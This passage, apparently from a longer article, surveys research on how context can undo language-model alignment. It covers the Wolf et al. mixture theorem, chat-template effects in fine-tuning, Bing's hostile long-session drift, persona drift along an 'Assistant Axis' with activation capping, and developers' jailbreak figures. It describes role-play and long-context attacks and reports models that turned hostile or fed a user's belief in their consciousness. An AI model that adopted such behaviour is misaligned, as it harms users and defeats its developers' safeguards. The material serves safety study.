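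The theory gives a reason to doubt the guess. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers to a single input less varied, and under the formula above, a narrower distribution rebounds more strongly. A fully trained model might therefore lose its refusals faster than an SFT-only model with the same score. But preference training may also bring the model closer to refusing every time, where the gate slows the first steps of reversal. Without a direct comparison, we can't tell which effect is larger.

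Most of these experiments also measured the loss of one behavior. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned models often stopped refusing harmful requests but still followed instructions. An SFT-only model could lose its refusals more or less easily than a fully trained one and still be just as hard to turn back into a text predictor.

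## Undoing alignment through the text the model sees

Text in the prompt can make a model stop behaving as its developer trained it to, even if its weights don't change. Post-training adjusts the probability of each answer given the text before it, and users supply much of that text. Developers train on a limited range of contexts and rely on the model to generalize to the rest. A suitable prompt can make a base model act like an assistant, and other text can make an assistant act less like one, especially if training changed little beyond the first few tokens of a refusal.

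### Context as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P(s)=\alpha\,P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

Here $s$ is a whole text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has any context. The components are mathematical and need not correspond to separate parts of the network. One can think of them as different sources of training text, some polite and some hostile. Post-training presumably makes $\alpha$ small.

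After a context $s$, the weights of the two components follow Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)}=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The last term grows with each sentence that is more typical of the ill-behaved component. Suppose the odds start at one in a million, a log-odds of −13.8, and each sentence adds 0.5. The odds become even after about 28 sentences:

| Sentences of context | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
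|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 24 | 14% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 32 | 90% |
| 36 | 98.5% |

The model would pass almost any test for the first 20 sentences, but 12 sentences later it would usually misbehave. Making the starting odds a thousand times lower would add only 14 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of the odds.

The theorem concerns the model's average behavior score, on a scale from −1 to 1. It assumes that the ill-behaved component's own score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the context. If that component also gains at least $\beta$ per sentence on average, some text can bring the whole model's score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. The text needs at most this many sentences:

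$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\Big)$$

With the numbers above and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is about 35 sentences.

In a conversation, the model's replies are also part of the context. A refusal is more typical of the well-behaved component, so it moves the odds back toward that component. If each user message adds 0.5 and each reply subtracts 0.3, reaching even odds takes 70 exchanges instead of 28 messages. But once the model starts giving bad replies, they move the odds further toward the badly behaved component. Wolf and colleagues also show that a developer gains only a little protection by generating several answers and keeping the best one. With 100 answers, the limit in this example rises by about nine sentences.

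### How much the argument assumes

The mixture equation is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be split into two parts. The theorem also requires two stronger assumptions, that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after every possible context and that each further sentence helps distinguish the two components, however long the text already is.

Real models may not meet either condition. A component that resembles hostile forum posts might produce civil text after a polite question. The two components might also grow more alike as they share more context, so that each new sentence shifts the odds less. If the gain from the $n$th sentence were $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, reaching even odds would take about 210 sentences. If it were $0.5/n$, it would take more than 500 billion, far more than any model can process. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to shrinking gains, but it matters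 in practice only if the gains shrink slowly enough.

To estimate the quantities in a real model, they compared Llama 2 13B chat with a copy fine-tuned to show the opposite behavior, which stood in for the ill-behaved component. Across experiments, they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ to be between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. For agreeableness, their fit implied that about three sentences would be enough to make the chat model disagreeable, and it did become disagreeable after a few. Putting the developer's standard safety instructions first delayed the change by about one sentence.

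These estimates are less certain than the experiment's result. The fine-tuned copy may differ from the chat model in style as well as behavior, and stylistic differences also increase $\beta$. The tests covered agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so they don't show how easily context would make the model help with something dangerous.

In the same experiment, the estimated $\beta$ was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model, which suggests a drawback of post-training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior, and therefore easier for a context to bring out. If post-training lowered the starting odds of bad behavior from one in 16 to one in a million but raised the gain per sentence from 0.1 to 0.5, reaching even odds would still take 28 sentences. The chat model had been through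 both SFT and RLHF, so their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the ill-behaved component altogether. These networks never assign any token a probability of exactly zero, but a model that gave a harmful answer one time in a million after every context would still meet this condition, because no context could make the answer more likely. Ordinary post-training probably doesn't remove the component, because it adjusts probabilities in the contexts that the developer samples. DPO, for example, left GPT-2's toxic neurons in place. A model that never learned a dangerous skill in pretraining would be more likely to meet the condition, although a user might be able to supply the missing information in the prompt.

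A safeguard outside the model, such as a separate program that reads the conversation, can withhold every answer, whereas a method that picks the best of 100 answers still has to return one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of one model that differ in such safeguards. Fable, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, for vetted users, has more permissive safeguards in those areas. Anthropic expects Fable's safeguards to block some harmless requests too, and they cover only the tasks that Anthropic chose to block.

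### The chat template as a condition

Almost every conversation in an assistant's post-training uses the chat template, so the trained behavior may depend partly on the template. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving Llama 2 7B chat 400 directly worded harmful requests, with and without the template. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 2.75% of the requests with the template and 11.75% without it. Most of its caution therefore didn't depend on the template, at least for requests this direct.

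The researchers then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems in several formats. Some formats included a safety prompt, a passage before the user's message that tells the model to be helpful but safe. These are the rates of harmful answers:

| Format during fine-tuning | Tested with chat markers | Tested with chat markers and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0% |
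| No chat markers | 7.83% | 0.42% |
| Chat markers | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The safety prompt worked well unless it had also been used in fine-tuning, where mathematics always followed it and a refusal never did. The model then did worse with the prompt than without it. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it when the model is in use. The model solved somewhat fewer mathematics problems this way, 30.0% compared with 33.5% when it had the safety prompt both times. The recommended method also worked better for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time, compared with 27% when it had the safety prompt both times.

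The method also helped with requests unlike those in ordinary safety data. Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 safety examples into the fine-tuning data, which nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests in most formats. But on 100 requests of an unfamiliar kind, a model still gave harmful answers 12% of the time when the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, compared with 4% when it was used only in testing. They say they don't yet understand why the method works. Fine-tuning may change behavior most strongly in the format it uses, so a safety prompt left out of fine-tuning would keep more of its earlier effect.

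The damage also extends beyond the training format. After fine-tuning with chat markers, the rate of harmful answers without them rose from 11.75% to 34%. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for student models trained on a teacher model's outputs in the chat template. In three model families and on two sets of harmful requests, these students were less safe than the assistants they started from, both with and without the template. The effect of removing only the speaker markers varied between models because the original assistants were already very sensitive to such changes.

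Evidence unrelated to safety also suggests that the chat template hides some of what a model shares with related models. *LLM DNA* (2025) compares models' responses to infer which models descend from which. It reports that its predictions became 1–3% more accurate when it omitted the template, so that both chat and base models continued a text.

### Bing's long conversations

The best-known case in a deployed system took only a long conversation, with no change to the template. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine as a limited preview in February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which it became hostile or emotional. Fortune (2023) cites one in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

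After the first week of testing, Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that the chatbot could become repetitive or give answers outside its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Copying tone is expected of a text predictor, since an angry exchange usually continues angrily. Microsoft said that most users wouldn't see this because it took a lot of prompting, although some sessions had lasted two hours.

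Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. In a second post under the same title, it said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* quotes Microsoft's explanation that the context has to be cleared after each session "so the model won't get confused". A new session used the same weights but none of the earlier conversation, which restored the default behavior without any training.

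Microsoft soon relaxed the limit. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports an increase to six turns per session, and its *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports a later increase from 10 to 15. Microsoft had first noticed trouble at 15 turns, but it was also improving the model, so the increase doesn't show that the original system would have been stable for that long. Microsoft also published no rates of misbehavior for different conversation lengths. The case shows that a deployed assistant's character could change within a conversation, but not how much of the change came from length and how much from what users said.

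### Measuring drift from the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this kind of change in a model's activations. They studied three open assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each character, then did the same for the model's ordinary answers. They subtracted the average of all the characters from the ordinary average and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis measures how close the model is to its default character.

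The axis was also close to the main direction along which the characters differed. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were near the other. Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to claim another identity. Qwen, for example, began to give itself a human name and years of work experience.

Part of this structure existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of two models and applied it to their base models, which then tended to describe themselves as helpful people, such as therapists or consultants. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from characters the base model had already learned, as the persona selection model would predict.

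To measure drift, the researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The assistants stayed close to their default when helping with programming or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three assistants showed this pattern with each of the three models that played the user. None of the simulated users was trying to defeat a safeguard.

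The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. This fits poorly with the simple mixture, in which evidence from every earlier sentence keeps its full weight. But a user's latest message also reflects the conversation so far, so the experiment doesn't rule out a gradual effect. A fresh session may help partly because users start it with an ordinary question.

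In one example, Qwen had taken on a criminal character and was answering unethical requests. Several ordinary requests for explanations and practical advice in the same session brought its activations back to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

Distance from the assistant was also moderately correlated with harmful behavior. In a test that asked harmful questions after role-play, the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers. Angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default character therefore makes harmful behavior possible, and the new character affects whether it happens.

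### Holding a model near its default

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which changes the activations $h$ only when their position along the axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

When $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2, and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

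They tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw out harmful answers. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three assistants, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a role. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% and left scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence about the same. At those starting rates, a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts producing harmful answers. The researchers also used these tests to choose the layers and threshold, so the cap might do less well on new tests.

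They then replayed several troubling conversations with the cap on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that the model was becoming conscious, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With the cap, it answered more cautiously and directed the user toward healthier behavior. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replay doesn't show how a person would have responded to the new answers.

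All three models were fully trained assistants without reasoning training, and the main experiment used simulated users. The results don't show whether an SFT-only model would drift sooner, or whether today's leading models drift in the same conversations.

### Recent figures from developers

In the system card (safety report) released with Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Anthropic reported that the model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that clearly broke the company's usage policy. Each test consisted of a single request, so the rate doesn't measure how the model would behave late in a long or manipulative conversation.

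More recent results are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model handled multi-turn conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. Its rate of harmless responses to single requests was also slightly lower. Anthropic's testing found no jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) of critical severity for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, but this doesn't mean that less severe ones are rare.

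Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company described the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as being as robust as Fable 5.1's, with fewer unnecessary blocks.

Companies are difficult to compare because they test resistance to attacks in different ways. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports how often attackers succeed over campaigns of 200 attempts, and that neither this measure nor OpenAI's gives a complete picture. The number of attempts matters a great deal, because an attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 independent attempts.

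Safety results also depend on the instructions and safeguards used with the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where safety instructions come before the conversation, than through its developer interface without them. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.
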